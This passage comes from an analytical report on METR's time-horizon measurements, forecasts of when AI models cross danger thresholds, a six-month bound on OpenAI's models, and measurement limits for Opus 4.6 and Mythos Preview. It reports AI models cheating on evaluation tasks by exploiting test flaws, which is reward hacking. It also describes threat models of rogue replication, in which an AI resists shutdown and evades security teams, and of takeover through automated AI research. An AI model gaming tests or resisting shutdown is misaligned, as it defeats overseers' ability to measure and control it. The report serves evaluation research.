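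A later version of METR's paper adds OpenAI's o3, which had a horizon of about 110 minutes. The doubling time fell only from 212 to 207 days, but the central date moved from late 2029 to mid-2029.

### Errors that all models share

Every model attempts the same tasks, so the errors in their horizons are not independent. Models also tend to succeed and fail at the same tasks, with an average correlation of about 0.73 between their results. One can write a model's measured horizon h as

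log h = a + b × d + u + e

where d is the model's release date, a and b are the level and slope of the true trend, u is an error that all the models share, and e is the model's own error. An easy suite makes u positive, which raises the estimate of a but not of b.

Suppose three models, released a year apart, have true horizons of 10, 30 and 90 minutes. If an easy task suite inflates each horizon by a factor of 1.5, the measured horizons are 15, 45 and 135 minutes. They still triple every year, so the growth rate is right, but each horizon is too high by a little over half a doubling. At 212 days per doubling, the forecast date would be about four months too early. Only adding tasks would reduce this error. Testing more models would not help, because each new model's horizon would be inflated by the same factor.

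The error no longer cancels if it varies with task length, because weak models' horizons depend mostly on short tasks and strong models' horizons on long ones. Kwa and colleagues found this when they repeated their analysis on SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software bugs whose repair times annotators had estimated. They counted bugs marked as under 15 minutes as 3.9-minute tasks, but METR's contractors took about 33 minutes on average to fix the four they tried. The estimates for bugs marked as one to four hours were close to the contractors' times. Weak models, which mostly solve short tasks, therefore looked weaker than they were. From Claude 3 Opus to o1, the horizon rose about sixfold on METR's own tasks and about sixtyfold on SWE-bench Verified. The SWE-bench Verified horizon doubled about every 70 days, which would have put the one-month horizon in mid-2026, about three years before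 the paper's own date.

METR may be underestimating how fast time horizons are growing, because its length estimates for the longest tasks are probably too short. METR based each task's length only on successful human attempts, and on long tasks people often failed more than half the time. If the estimates are too short, the strongest models have longer horizons than METR reports.

The choice of people whose working times define task length can also cause a large error in level. METR compared outside contractors with the maintainers of one of its own software projects on a few real problems. The contractors took 5 to 18 times as long, mainly because they did not know the code, and the AI models' results matched what the contractors' times would predict. If a danger threshold means a month of work by someone who already knows the system, horizons on this kind of work would be 5 to 18 times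 shorter. At 212 days per doubling, the crossing would come 16 to 29 months later. The comparison covers too few problems to determine the factor precisely, but a shift of that size would be as large as the width of the published interval.

### Which models to count

The choice of models affects the growth rate more directly. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) re-estimated the trend on the enlarged suite and found doubling times of 196.5 days for models since 2019, 130.8 days since 2023 and 88.6 days since 2024. The best model, Claude Opus 4.5, had a horizon of 320 minutes. Reaching 167 hours, which is 31 times as long, would take about five doublings. The table counts those doublings from the model's release in November 2025 and also shows the best horizon each fit predicts for the end of 2026.

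| Models counted | Doubling time | Horizon at end of 2026 | Date of 167-hour horizon |
|---|---|---|---|
| Since 2019 | 196.5 days | 22 hours | July 2028 |
| Since 2023 | 130.8 days | 45 hours | September 2027 |
| Since 2024 | 88.6 days | 124 hours | February 2027 |

Changing the starting year moves the crossing date by almost 18 months. If Opus 4.5's true horizon were half or twice the measured one, the date would move by only three months on the fastest fit and six and a half months on the slowest. These horizons predate METR's March 2026 correction, which lowered recent values by up to 20%, or about a third of a doubling.

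All three dates fall before late 2028, the start of the first forecast's 80% interval. If the time horizon had doubled every 212 days, it would have grown from Claude 3.7 Sonnet's 59 minutes in February 2025 to about 144 minutes by November, less than half of what METR measured for Opus 4.5. Resampling the old data could not have accounted for this faster growth, because every resampled trend was drawn from the same set of earlier models.

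A long window includes more models, so one unusual model matters less. But it assumes that the same growth rate applies to GPT-2 and to models that developers train and use quite differently. A short window avoids that assumption but includes very few models. *METR time horizons now 10x year* notes that only six models supported the faster trend that METR reported for 2024. Kwa and colleagues gave a doubling time for 2024 models of 104 days in the first version of their paper and 143 days in the later one. They had little confidence in the recent trend, but they found that o3 lay further above the long-run line than chance would easily explain (p = 0.006).

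A forecaster who chooses the window after looking at the chart, starting the fit where the line seems to bend, will overstate the evidence for a change. To address this, Kwa and colleagues suggested change-point analysis, a statistical test of whether and when a slope changed.

Changing the tasks can also change the slope. *METR have released Time Horizons 1.1*, a post on LessWrong, reports that the doubling time since 2023 was 165 days on the old suite and 131 days on the new one, which contains more long tasks. If we start from Opus 4.5's time horizon of 320 minutes, a doubling time of 165 days would put the crossing in February 2028, more than five months later than the new fit does. The doubling time since 2019 stayed at 196 days. METR kept the old estimates for the three earliest models in that fit, and it describes the new trend as slightly less straight.

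Later results have changed the two longer fits very little. Poleg's *Data Dashboard*, with data up to April 2026, lists METR's doubling times as about 188 days for the full series and 129 days since 2023. In principle, results at the end of 2026 should show which fit is best, since the predicted horizons are so far apart. *I underestimated AI capabilities again*, by a METR employee, made a similar calculation from the long-run slope and got somewhat less than 20 hours. However, METR's fits exclude models with horizons above 16 hours, so all three predictions lie outside the range that METR uses.

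### Which curve to fit

The line may also not be straight. In *METR’s data can’t distinguish between trajectories* (2026), Jonas Moss reanalysed METR's results up to GPT-5.2, which OpenAI released in December 2025. METR estimates a horizon for each model and then draws a line through the horizons. Moss estimated everything together using item response theory, a method from educational testing that infers students' abilities and the difficulty of exam questions from the same answers. In his model, the chance of success rises with ability minus difficulty, where

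difficulty = a + b × log(human time) + a random term for each task

ability = f(release date) + a random term for each AI model

Moss tried four shapes for f. One is a straight line, which means exponential growth in task length because ability is on a logarithmic scale. A quadratic curve accelerates, a power law can accelerate or slow down, and a saturating curve levels off at a ceiling.

All four fitted about equally well. They differed by at most about six points on a standard score for predicting left-out results, and their predicted success rates were almost equally accurate. Their crossing dates differed much more. The table gives Moss's mean dates at 50% success with 95% credible intervals, which have a 95% probability of containing the true date if the model and its starting assumptions are right.

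| Curve | One month | 95% interval | 125 years | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | Sep 2028 | Mar 2028 – May 2029 | Jul 2032 | Jun 2031 – Oct 2033 |
| Quadratic | Nov 2027 | Mar 2027 – Oct 2028 | Dec 2029 | Jul 2028 – Mar 2032 |
| Power law | Jan 2028 | May 2027 – Jan 2029 | Jun 2030 | Dec 2028 – Jan 2033 |
| Saturating | almost never | – | almost never | – |

The linear and quadratic dates are ten months apart for the one-month horizon and 31 months apart for 125 years of work, a level Moss associates with the automated coder in the AI Futures Project's model. The horizon has to double about ten and a half times to grow from one month to 125 years. That takes 46 months on the straight line and 25 on the quadratic curve, where the average doubling takes 2.4 months. Moss warns that all the intervals are too narrow, because he treated the human task times as exactly known.

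Moss's dates are also later than METR's figures imply. His straight line assumes that task length doubles every 4.3 months, the same pace as METR's fit since 2023. Starting from Opus 4.5's score, that pace reaches 167 hours in September 2027, a year before his mean date. If Moss counted a calendar month of about 730 hours, that would explain nine months of the difference. The gaps between his curves are safer to use than the dates.

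Moss also tried a curve with a finite-time singularity, meaning that it reaches infinity on a particular date. His Bayesian analysis started with a range of plausible dates, and METR's results hardly changed it, so they contain almost no information about when a singularity would occur. Kwa and colleagues had found that a hyperbola, which can also reach infinity at a finite date, fitted the horizons from 2019 to 2025 poorly, but this rules out only one curve of this kind. They avoided more flexible curves because extra parameters would probably overfit data from 11 models, and they noted that the early part of a saturating curve looks much like an exponential.

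Thomas Kwa replied to Moss that METR has data going back to 2019, and guessed that a straight line and a slightly accelerating power law would fit the whole period best. Moss refitted his curves to all the data and found that their scores were even closer together, within about three points. None of the smooth curves fit well around a visible kink between the models before Claude 3.5 Sonnet and those after it. Moss had considered a line with a single break around the release of o1 but did not fit one. Fitting one would be useful because growth after a single break continues at a steady new rate, while a quadratic curve keeps accelerating.

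In all his versions, Moss assumes that difficulty rises linearly with the logarithm of human time, and he saw little sign of curvature. Nguyen and Fithian allowed the relation to curve, and their version predicted results on left-out tasks better than the straight-line version on all 12 of their measures. The curve mainly improved the estimates for models with horizons of 2 to 15 minutes. For the strongest models, which matter most for the crossing date, the two versions gave nearly the same estimates.

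### What an 80% success rate means

If the danger requires greater reliability, the crossing comes later. In the later version of METR's paper, horizons at 80% success doubled about as fast as those at 50% (every 204 days versus 207) but were four to six times shorter. *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025) puts the delay between 50% and 80% success on the same task at about 14 months, or two doublings. With a doubling time of 4.3 months, two doublings would take less than nine months.

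Moss points out that "80% success" at a given task length can mean that a model succeeds 80% of the time on a task of average difficulty for that length, or on a randomly chosen task of that length. The difference matters because equally long tasks vary so much in difficulty. Moss estimates that a task one standard deviation harder than average is as hard for AI as an average task 4.7 times as long. The two definitions give the same horizon at 50% success, but at 80%, hard tasks lower the overall success rate more than easy ones can raise it, because the success rate on any task can't exceed 100%.

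| Curve | One month, average task | One month, random task | 125 years, average task | 125 years, random task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | Feb 2029 | Oct 2030 | Dec 2032 | Aug 2034 |
| Quadratic | Feb 2028 | Jan 2029 | Feb 2030 | Dec 2030 |
| Power law | Apr 2028 | Jun 2029 | Sep 2030 | Sep 2031 |

Moss says in his summary that the definition changes the date by no more than about a year. His table supports this for the quadratic curve, where the delay is 10 to 11 months, and roughly for the power law, where it is 12 to 14. On the straight line, the delay is 20 months at both thresholds, which the same post later gives as about 1.7 years. The summary is therefore right only if growth accelerates.

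The horizons confirm the longer delay. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Moss estimates an 80% horizon of 21.1 minutes on average tasks and 0.8 minutes on random ones. The two differ by a factor of 26, or 4.7 doublings, which take 20 months at 4.3 months each. On an accelerating curve, 4.7 doublings take less time because later doublings are shorter.

Moss had also claimed that METR's 80% horizons describe average tasks and so overstate ability about tenfold. Kwa disagreed because METR fits its curve to all attempts at tasks of a given length, including the hard ones, which he thought made its horizons closer to the random-task definition. Moss conceded that he had described METR's method wrongly but doubted that it matched either definition. For the latest model in the analysis, which Kwa took to be Opus 4.5, METR's 80% horizon was 42 minutes, compared with Moss's estimates of about 110 minutes for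 average tasks and 5 minutes for random ones.

Alex Barry, a statistician who works with METR, agreed that the random-task definition is right, but his own Bayesian model gave 80% horizons about twice as long as METR's for recent leading models. He suspected that Moss had overestimated how much difficulty varies, because some task lengths are only estimates. Barry recalled hearing that, for some tasks with both an estimate and a timed attempt, only 60% of the estimates came within a factor of three of the measured time. Moss's model treats such errors as real differences in difficulty, while Barry's handles estimated tasks separately. The problem is worst for the longest tasks, which matter most for forecasts, because only about 5 of the 30 longest had a timed human attempt. Moss thought Barry's explanation was plausible.

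Twice METR's 42 minutes is 84 minutes, about four doublings above Moss's 5 minutes, or 17 months at his growth rate. People who use the same definition and largely the same results still disagree by that much. The particular project a developer worries about may also be unusually easy or hard for its length. If Moss's estimate of the spread in difficulty is right, a project one standard deviation easier or harder than average would move the crossing nearly ten months earlier or later.

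### Whether growth is faster than exponential

Fits to more recent models give shorter doubling times, as one would expect if growth were superexponential. Moss's power law, which could have curved either way, also curved upwards. But a single change from slow to fast exponential growth could produce both results, and the cause of that change might not recur.

Kwa and colleagues suggest the faster growth since 2024 may come from reinforcement learning that trains models to carry out long sequences of actions. They think more of this training will probably keep growth above the old rate, though developers may have made the easiest gains first. *METR time horizons now 10x year* expects growth to slow again in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning uses a large share of computing budgets. Developers can quickly increase the computing used for reinforcement learning while it is a small part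 of the budget, but after that it can grow little faster than the budget itself.

Limits on computing power are also a reason to expect slower growth in the long run. Between GPT-2 and the leading models of early 2025, training compute grew at least 10,000-fold while the horizon doubled about 11 times. If that crude relation held, five more doublings would require roughly 70 times as much compute, and a 125-year horizon would require several hundred thousand times as much. Kwa and colleagues doubt that compute can grow by many more orders of magnitude within five years, though better algorithms could make up part of the shortfall.

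The main argument for future acceleration is that AI will speed up AI research. Kwa and colleagues expect substantial automation of that research once horizons reach tens of hours, which would shorten the wait for the one-month horizon. The trend reaches 20 hours two doublings after Opus 4.5's five hours, so the speed-up would begin before the one-month threshold, and the data behind the forecast would not include it. An AI that could do everything human experts can would have an infinite horizon, which also implies that the trend will bend upward at some point, but not when.

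The AI Futures Project's timelines model represents the bend by a single number, the "doubling difficulty growth factor". According to Kwa, changing it can move the forecast arrival of the first automated coder from 2028 to 2050. A value of 1 means steady exponential growth, which gives 2035 under one project member's preferred settings. The model also allows growth to slow down, so the date can be later still.

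The table uses a simplified calculation to show why this number has such a large effect. It starts from a time horizon of 320 minutes in November 2025, with a first doubling that takes 4.3 months, and assumes 2,000 working hours per year.

| Each doubling takes | One month | 125 years |
|---|---|---|
| 10% less time than the last | May 2027 | October 2028 |
| The same time | September 2027 | June 2031 |
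| 10% more time than the last | January 2028 | January 2038 |

The one-month horizon is only five doublings away, so small changes in the curve's bend move its date by about four months in either direction, which is less than the effect of the fitting window. The 125-year horizon is more than 15 doublings away, so the same changes spread its possible dates over nine years.

In January 2026, Kwa wrote that he still stood by the long-run slope of one doubling every six to seven months and by the extrapolation to a one-month horizon in 2030. He argued that errors in individual measurements hardly affect the slope, because the task lengths span a factor of about 10,000. The slope would be about the same, for example, whether GPT-2's horizon was half a second or three seconds. He thought there was too little data for many analyses of smaller subsets.

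His growth rate has proved more accurate than his date. Opus 4.5's time horizon of 320 minutes would have to double about every ten months to reach 167 hours as late as the start of 2030, which is slower than any of METR's fits. Even if the horizon started at 1 hour 49 minutes, the bottom of METR's original interval for that model, it would reach 167 hours in May 2029 by doubling every 196.5 days. A developer that plans for 2030 is therefore assuming that growth will slow.

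## A six-month upper bound on OpenAI's models, and how capability forecasts have fared

A developer may not need to know when its models will cross a danger threshold if it can show that none will do so before the next assessment. METR tried to show this for OpenAI in November 2025, when OpenAI released a coding model called GPT-5.1-Codex-Max. It calculated that OpenAI's models could plausibly reach a time horizon of at most 13 hours 25 minutes by April 2026, and argued that models at that level would still not be dangerous in the two ways it was studying.

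### What METR wanted to rule out

METR calls the first danger AI R&D automation, in which AI makes AI researchers more than ten times as fast or sets off a very rapid rise in capability in some other way. The second is rogue replication, in which an AI system obtains and keeps the money and computers it needs to run, and resists being shut down. METR thinks an AI takeover is unlikely if neither is possible. Its assessment did not cover misuse, weapons, persuasion, sabotage inside the company, or whether the model's goals were safe.

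Both dangers could arise inside a company before it releases a model, so METR had to consider models that OpenAI had not yet built. It had already done this for GPT-5 in August 2025, when it concluded that further "incremental" development, meaning a gain no larger than the one from OpenAI's o3 to GPT-5, was unlikely to bring either danger. METR lists horizons of 94 minutes for o3 and 138 minutes for GPT-5 on its original task suite, so an equal proportional gain would have covered models with horizons of up to about 3 hours 20 minutes.

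That assurance had no end date, and it would not have applied to OpenAI's next model if that model had made a larger gain. METR later wrote that such statements should refer to inputs, such as months or computing power, to avoid circularity. Its assurance for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max covered the next six months, provided no exceptional breakthrough or increase in computing power occurred.

METR measured a 50% time horizon of 2 hours 42 minutes for the new model, with a 95% confidence interval from 75 to 350 minutes. GPT-5 had scored 2 hours 17 minutes. The result fell between the predictions from METR's seven-month and four-month doubling times. METR also gave the model two software projects that it estimated would take a skilled programmer more than 20 hours each. The model and an earlier checkpoint of it failed all five attempts at each project, as GPT-5 had. Five failures are weak evidence about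 one project, because a model with a 45% chance of success on each attempt would still fail five independent attempts about 5% of the time.

### How the 97.5th-percentile method works

METR used a hierarchical bootstrap, the same kind of resampling that produces its confidence intervals. Each resample gave a growth rate for OpenAI's models over the past years and a horizon for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max. METR then projected that horizon forward at that growth rate:

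projected horizon = present horizon × 2^((days since release + 60) / doubling time in days)

The 60 days allow for the possibility that OpenAI was using an equally capable model internally that long before the release. They raise every projected horizon by about 22% if the doubling time is seven months, and by about 41% if it is four months. METR chose the 60-day figure before OpenAI told it anything on the subject, and later received confidential information that made it more confident in its conclusion.

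For each future date, METR took the 97.5th percentile of the projections, the value that only one resample in 40 exceeds. Each resample has to supply both the level and the growth rate because the two estimates come from the same tasks and models. Taking the 97.5th percentile of each separately would also give a much more extreme result, since if they were independent, both would be that high in only one resample in 1,600.

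The bound for April 2026 is about five times the measured horizon. A model that really started at 350 minutes, the top of the interval, would reach the bound with a doubling time of about six months. One that started at 162 minutes would need to double about every three months. Uncertainty about how capable the model already was can therefore explain much of the gap between the measurement and the bound, even if growth did not speed up.

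This also makes the bound sensitive to scoring. METR checked 385 attempts for cheating, such as exploiting a flaw in the test instead of doing the task. An automated monitor flagged 27, and human reviewers confirmed 14. Marking those 14 as failures reduced the estimated horizon from about 3 hours 50 minutes to 2 hours 42 minutes. METR also found seven faulty tasks that a capable model might fail for reasons unrelated to its ability. The last column of the table raises the bound in proportion to the starting horizon, a rough calculation that assumes the growth rate stays the same.

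| Scoring of GPT-5.1-Codex-Max | Horizon | Bound for April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| METR's standard method | 2 h 42 min | 13 h 25 min |
| Without the seven faulty tasks | 3 h 28 min | about 17 h |
| Cheating counted as success | about 3 h 50 min | about 19 h |
| Both changes | about 5 h 15 min | about 26 h |

Dropping the faulty tasks probably would change the growth rate little, because it raised GPT-5's horizon by the same 28%. METR expected most extensions of the existing trend to give a bound below 20 hours, which it considered still too low for either danger. The most generous scoring, which counts cheating as success, would push the bound above 20 hours. METR had good reasons not to score that way, and it said that even a present horizon of 5 hours 15 minutes seemed far from concerning. But a developer that starts a six-month projection from that horizon cannot rely on the 20-hour figure.

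The calculation also leaves out some of the scatter that a prediction interval would include. If the trend were at 13 hours 25 minutes, a model with a horizon 1.5 times as long would be at 20 hours.

### What the bound assumed

The bound applied only to OpenAI's models, not to any that Anthropic or Google might build, because its growth rate came from OpenAI's models and its starting point was the newest of them.

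It also assumed that the trend would continue. METR said it could not rule out an algorithmic breakthrough or an especially large increase in computing power, and it gave no probability for either. The 97.5% therefore describes the bound's reliability only if the trend holds. METR had been making forward projections for just eight months and acknowledged that the trend might be less informative than it hoped.

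Finally, METR relied on statements from OpenAI, which it assumed were true and did not verify. OpenAI said that it had not artificially suppressed the model's relevant abilities or directly trained it to hide bad intentions in its written reasoning, and that it had shared any technique known to improve performance drastically. It also said that it knew of no evidence contradicting METR's main results, and that the results fitted the growth in its effective compute. The statement about compute matters most for a forecast, because a developer can see a planned increase in computing power before any outsider sees its effects.

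METR had little time to find its own errors. It received the first checkpoint on 4 November. On 12 November, OpenAI told it that a bug might have affected the final checkpoint and that METR should ideally repeat the tests. METR sent OpenAI a preliminary report two days later. OpenAI's communications and legal teams had to approve publication. METR says it changed none of its conclusions as a result, but that OpenAI could legally have blocked any that depended on confidential information.

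### From hours to danger

A bound in hours is reassuring only if METR knows roughly how many hours the dangers require. METR gave no number for either danger. It argued that 20 hours was too low to pose them, which supports a verdict for six months but doesn't show how large the safety margin is. A trend that doubled every four months would cross a danger threshold of 25 hours about six weeks after reaching 20, but would take a year to cross a threshold of 160.

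METR first argues that a model with a 20-hour horizon would be unreliable. It would fail at least half the time on software projects longer than that, such as recreating a Flash video game by playing it. Its 80% horizon would probably be about five hours, a quarter as long, so it would fail more than one time in five on day-long research tasks, and people would have to check its work.

For AI research, METR combines this with a limit on how much any tool can speed up a process that still needs people. If the people's remaining work takes a share r of the original time, then:

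largest possible speed-up = 1 / r

METR estimates that, at least in some areas, reviewing, correcting and fully understanding AI-written code takes more than 10% of the time needed to write it by hand. If the average were 10%, researchers could become at most ten times as fast, even if the AI wrote code instantly, and at 20% the limit would be five times.

The formula is sound, but r is not fixed. Researchers can spend less time on review when automated tests catch most errors or when they can accept a few bad results. They can also run several attempts and keep the best one, though this helps less when repeated attempts at a task end the same way. Even so, a 50% success rate limits research less when checking a result takes little effort.

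METR's definition of danger requires a tenfold speed-up, but a much smaller one could also break the trend its forecast depends on. If AI made all of the work behind new models three times as fast, six months of progress would take two months, and METR's six-month bound would be far too low. Such a uniform speed-up is unlikely because computing power is limited and researchers would still have to wait for experiments to run.

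METR then argues that AI models do worse in real work than on its tasks, so the projected horizon overstates what they could do. It notes that models that could complete hour-long programming tasks had made disastrous mistakes when running a vending machine or organising a party. It also cites its own early 2025 study, in which experienced open-source programmers gained little or nothing from AI tools, although models at the time had horizons of about an hour.

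These examples support the direction of METR's claim but not its size. The models in the programmer study had horizons less than a tenth as long as the bound, and nobody had measured the gap at 13 hours. METR's comparison of outside contractors with the maintainers of its own software provides some better evidence. The maintainers worked 5 to 18 times as fast. If that ratio held for OpenAI's staff, a 13-hour horizon would correspond to about 45 minutes to 2 hours 40 minutes of an insider's work. A tenfold speed-up of OpenAI's research therefore looks unlikely at the bound, although the comparison covered only a few problems.

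The argument is stronger for rogue replication. A system that has escaped its developer must deal with fraud checks, police and security teams, and one mistake may expose it. Having many copies would help only if one copy's failure did not lead investigators to the others.

### What OpenAI and Anthropic had by April 2026

METR later measured three OpenAI models released during the period. The table compares them with Anthropic's two strongest models. The figures use METR's standard scoring, and a correction in March 2026 slightly lowered some of the recent ones.

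| Model | Date | 50% horizon |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | December 2025 | 6.6 h |
| GPT-5.3-Codex | February 2026 | 6.5 h |
| GPT-5.4 | March 2026 | 5.7 h |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 12 h |
| Claude Mythos Preview | evaluated March 2026 | at least 16 h |

OpenAI's best measured result was about half the bound, so the bound held for the company it covered, though the measurements are too imprecise to be certain. According to Dan (2026), in *2026-02-05 Daily Ai News*, METR's interval for GPT-5.2 ran from 3 hours 20 minutes to 17 hours 30 minutes, so the model's true horizon could have been above 13 hours. Smith, in an AI-generated news report, puts GPT-5.4 at 5.7 hours under the standard scoring rules but at about 13 hours, almost the bound, if successful cheating counts.

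METR had also replaced its task suite in January 2026, after calculating the bound. The new suite gave most recent models longer horizons. GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, for example, rose from 2 hours 53 minutes, METR's last estimate on the old suite, to 3 hours 57 minutes. A bound calculated on the new suite would also have been higher, at about 18 hours if it rose in the same proportion, so OpenAI's models were further below the bound than they appear from the raw figures.

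METR's measurements have a gap at the end of the period. Its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, which it updates with new measurements, lists GPT-5.5 among the models without a horizon. The next OpenAI model with a published result is GPT-5.6 Sol, which METR (2026) reported on 26 June. That is after the six months, but the bound was also meant to cover internal models. If OpenAI had Sol 60 days earlier, the lead time METR itself allows for, then it had the model internally in late April.

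Sol's standard horizon was 11.3 hours, below the bound, but the interval ran from 5 to 40 hours. Counting cheating as success raised the estimate above 270 hours. METR treated none of these figures as robust. It did not believe that Sol would enable fully automated AI research, so its earlier conclusion about danger seems to have been right for OpenAI's models, though the horizon estimate can't confirm this.

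The bound was too low for the industry as a whole. Anthropic's Mythos Preview passed 13 hours 25 minutes in March, before the forecast date. METR could give only a minimum of 16 hours for the model because its task suite contains too few longer tasks. The equivalent bound on the new suite is about 18 hours, so it is unknown whether Mythos exceeded that bound or the 20 hours that METR considered safe.

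The method might have produced a wide enough range for Anthropic if METR had started from an Anthropic model. Claude Opus 4.5, released in the same month as GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, had a horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes on the old suite, and five times that is about 24 hours. METR's full calculation would probably have given more, because the top of Opus 4.5's interval was 4.4 times its point estimate, compared with 2.2 times for the OpenAI model. A bound of 24 hours or more could have included Mythos, but it would have exceeded 20 hours, so METR could not have used the same argument to call the next six months safe.

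OpenAI could plan with a bound on its own models, but a government deciding when to require safeguards would have needed a bound for each leading developer, or one based on the strongest model from any of them. METR published Opus 4.5's horizon on 19 December 2025, one month after the OpenAI assessment, so the information needed to correct the bound was available early in the six-month period.

Checking the bound also took time. METR published GPT-5.2's horizon on 4 February, almost two months after the model's release. METR says that a single evaluation usually takes at least one to two weeks, and that it cannot promise to test every important model. The list of model reports in METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* contains none on an OpenAI model between GPT-5.1-Codex-Max on 19 November and Sol on 26 June. The six-month forecast expired more than a month before the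 Sol report appeared. OpenAI did take part in METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, but that exercise examined a different question, the risk that AI agents inside four companies might act against their developers' wishes.

### The record of other forecasts

One success is very weak evidence that a 97.5% bound holds 97.5% of the time, because a bound that fails 10% of the time would also pass most single tests. Rejecting a 10% failure rate at the usual 5% level would take 29 successes in a row, and the tests would have to be independent. METR's forecasts are not independent, since an error in the task suite affects all of them. Other forecasts give a better idea of how large errors can be and in which direction they run.

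In the largest well-known miss, forecasters underestimated progress. In August 2021, the statistician Jacob Steinhardt commissioned professional forecasters to predict the best scores on several benchmarks in June 2022, and he reported the results in *AI Forecasting: One Year In* (2022). On MATH, a set of competition mathematics problems, they expected 12.7%, but the best model scored 50.3%, far outside their 90% range. They had not expected a score of about 50% until 2025, less than four years after the forecast, so their predicted date was about three years too late. On the multiple-choice exam MMLU, they expected 57.1% and the result was 67.5%, a much smaller underestimate.

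Forecasts based on fitted curves have made similar errors. In *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities*, Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues (2025) tested six methods on past results and chose one that predicts a model's rating in head-to-head comparisons from its release date, then its benchmark score from that rating. For SWE-bench Verified, the set of real software bugs, the method forecast that by the start of 2026 the best systems would solve 87% and models with only simple tools would solve 54%.

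Anthropic reported 80.9% for Opus 4.5 in November 2025, so the first forecast was slightly too high. The second was much too low, since the same model solved about 74% with a very simple set of tools. The forecasters had expected good tools to add 33 percentage points, but newer models depended on them far less. A developer that tested only with simple tools and trusted the lower forecast would have underestimated what a model could do with them, even though the forecast for the best systems was nearly right. The paper had warned that its forecasts might be too conservative because they did not account for models that use more computation while answering.

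Within a single month, METR's time horizons were higher than people expected for one model and lower for another. In an informal Twitter poll in February 2026, respondents on average expected 7.9 hours for Claude Opus 4.6 and 8.7 hours for GPT-5.3-Codex. METR's figures were about 12 and 6.5 hours, so the poll was about a third too low for Claude and a third too high for GPT. Respondents also wrongly expected OpenAI's model to have a longer horizon than Anthropic's. The longest horizon they expected for either model, 8.7 hours, was nearly half a doubling below the longest METR measured, about 12 hours.

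*AI 2027*, a scenario the AI Futures Project published in April 2025, predicted faster progress than occurred, the opposite of the MATH forecasters' error. It predicted that AI agents would solve 85% of SWE-bench Verified by mid-2025, but the best reported score that summer was about 75%. In early 2026, the project graded its 2025 predictions and estimated that progress on the measures it could quantify had run at about 65% of the predicted pace. At that speed, an event predicted to be 12 months away would arrive after about 18. Because the scenario gave no interval for the pace, the grading shows the size of the error but not whether the project had been overconfident. A developer that timed its safeguards to the scenario would have had them ready several months too soon, while one that relied on the MATH forecast would have been about three years too late.

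## Measuring models that outrun the task suite: Opus 4.6, Mythos Preview and GPT-5.6 Sol

Steinhardt's forecasters and the AI Futures Project misjudged the pace of progress from known starting scores. For the strongest models of 2026, the starting point is also uncertain. Claude Opus 4.6, Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.6 Sol complete so much of METR's task suite that their estimated time horizons depend on a few long tasks and on the assumptions behind the fitted curve.

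METR can locate a model's 50% horizon only if the suite contains both tasks the model completes and tasks it fails. In January 2026, METR enlarged the suite from 170 tasks to 228 and raised the number that take people at least eight hours from 14 to 31. None takes longer than 30 hours, and only about five of the longest have a timed human attempt. Within weeks, METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) described even the enlarged suite as nearly saturated.

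Thirty-one tasks give only a loose estimate of a success rate. If a model completes 20 of them, and the tasks are independent trials, the 95% confidence interval for its true success rate on such tasks runs from about 48% to 81%. Its 50% horizon could be close to the typical length of those tasks or far beyond it. With 14 tasks and the same share of successes, the interval would run from 39% to 90%.

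Forecasting from a fitted trend line instead of the newest model's score gives limited protection against an error in that score, at least when the fit covers only recent models. The newest point affects both the level and the slope of the line because it lies at the end. Suppose six models appear four months apart, their true horizons double every four months, and the newest has a true horizon of 10 hours. A threshold of 160 hours is then 16 months away. If METR measures the newest model's horizon as 20 hours and the others exactly, the fitted doubling time falls to 3.5 months and the line predicts a crossing in about 12 months. A forecaster who started from the newest score and assumed a four-month doubling time would make almost the same error.

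### Claude Opus 4.6: twelve hours or seven

METR estimated a time horizon of about 12 hours for Opus 4.6, twice its figure for GPT-5.2, which OpenAI had released two months earlier. But the 95% interval ran from 5 to 66 hours. The upper bound is more than twice the length of the longest task, so it comes from extending the fitted curve beyond the data. METR's David Rein stressed on Twitter that his colleagues mean it when they call the measurement "extremely noisy". Lee, who quotes him, concludes that the apparent acceleration over those months may be a statistical artefact.

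Alex Barry, the statistician who questioned Moss's 80% horizons, wrote *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* for METR in March 2026. The note examines how much horizon estimates depend on the analysis, and begins with an error that METR had just corrected. METR chooses each model's horizon h and steepness β to make its observed successes and failures as probable as possible. Until 3 March, the calculation also included a penalty on β², which made every curve slightly too shallow. The penalty tended to shorten the 50% horizons of weak models and lengthen those of strong ones, which made growth look faster. Correcting the error reduced recent horizons by up to 20%, or 1.3 months of progress at a doubling time of four months.

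A small change in steepness matters because most of a strong model's results come from tasks shorter than its horizon. The logistic curve links the two usual horizons as follows:

80% horizon = h × (1/4)^(1/β)

Barry's figures imply an 80% horizon of about 70 minutes for Opus 4.6, one-tenth of its 50% horizon. That ratio corresponds to a β of about 0.6. If β were 0.8 and the 80% horizon were still 70 minutes, the 50% horizon would be 6.6 hours, and only results on long tasks can show which curve is right.

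Failures on easy tasks distort the steepness of the fitted curve. The logistic curve predicts almost certain success on very short tasks, but AI models occasionally fail them anyway. If a model succeeds 90% of the time where the curve predicts 99.9%, its results are very improbable under that curve, so the fitting procedure flattens the whole curve. Barry tested this by changing all of Opus 4.6's failures on tasks shorter than 15 minutes to successes. Its 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, although the altered results were strictly better than the real ones. Its 80% horizon almost doubled, to more than two hours.

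Barry then tried eleven other ways of estimating success from task length. One multiplies every predicted success rate by 0.995, so that a model always has some chance of failing. Another drops the formula and averages the results of all tasks within a factor of two of a given length. For Opus 4.6, reasonable methods differed by a factor of about 1.5 in the 50% horizon and 2 in the 80% horizon. To compare the methods, he left out one family of related tasks at a time, refitted the curve and predicted the results on the omitted family. The most accurate version used an equally steep curve for every AI model and gave Opus 4.6 a 50% horizon of about 8 hours 20 minutes.

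A few tasks can change a horizon estimate as much as the choice of curve does. About 15% of the suite is public, including all five tasks from RE-Bench, a collection of machine-learning research problems. Leaving out the public tasks usually changes a 50% horizon by 5% to 10%, but it cut Opus 4.6's from 11 hours 59 minutes to 7 hours 11 minutes. Four RE-Bench tasks account for almost all of the drop. Opus 4.6 succeeded on 86% to 100% of its attempts at each of them, up from 0% to 50% for Opus 4.5.

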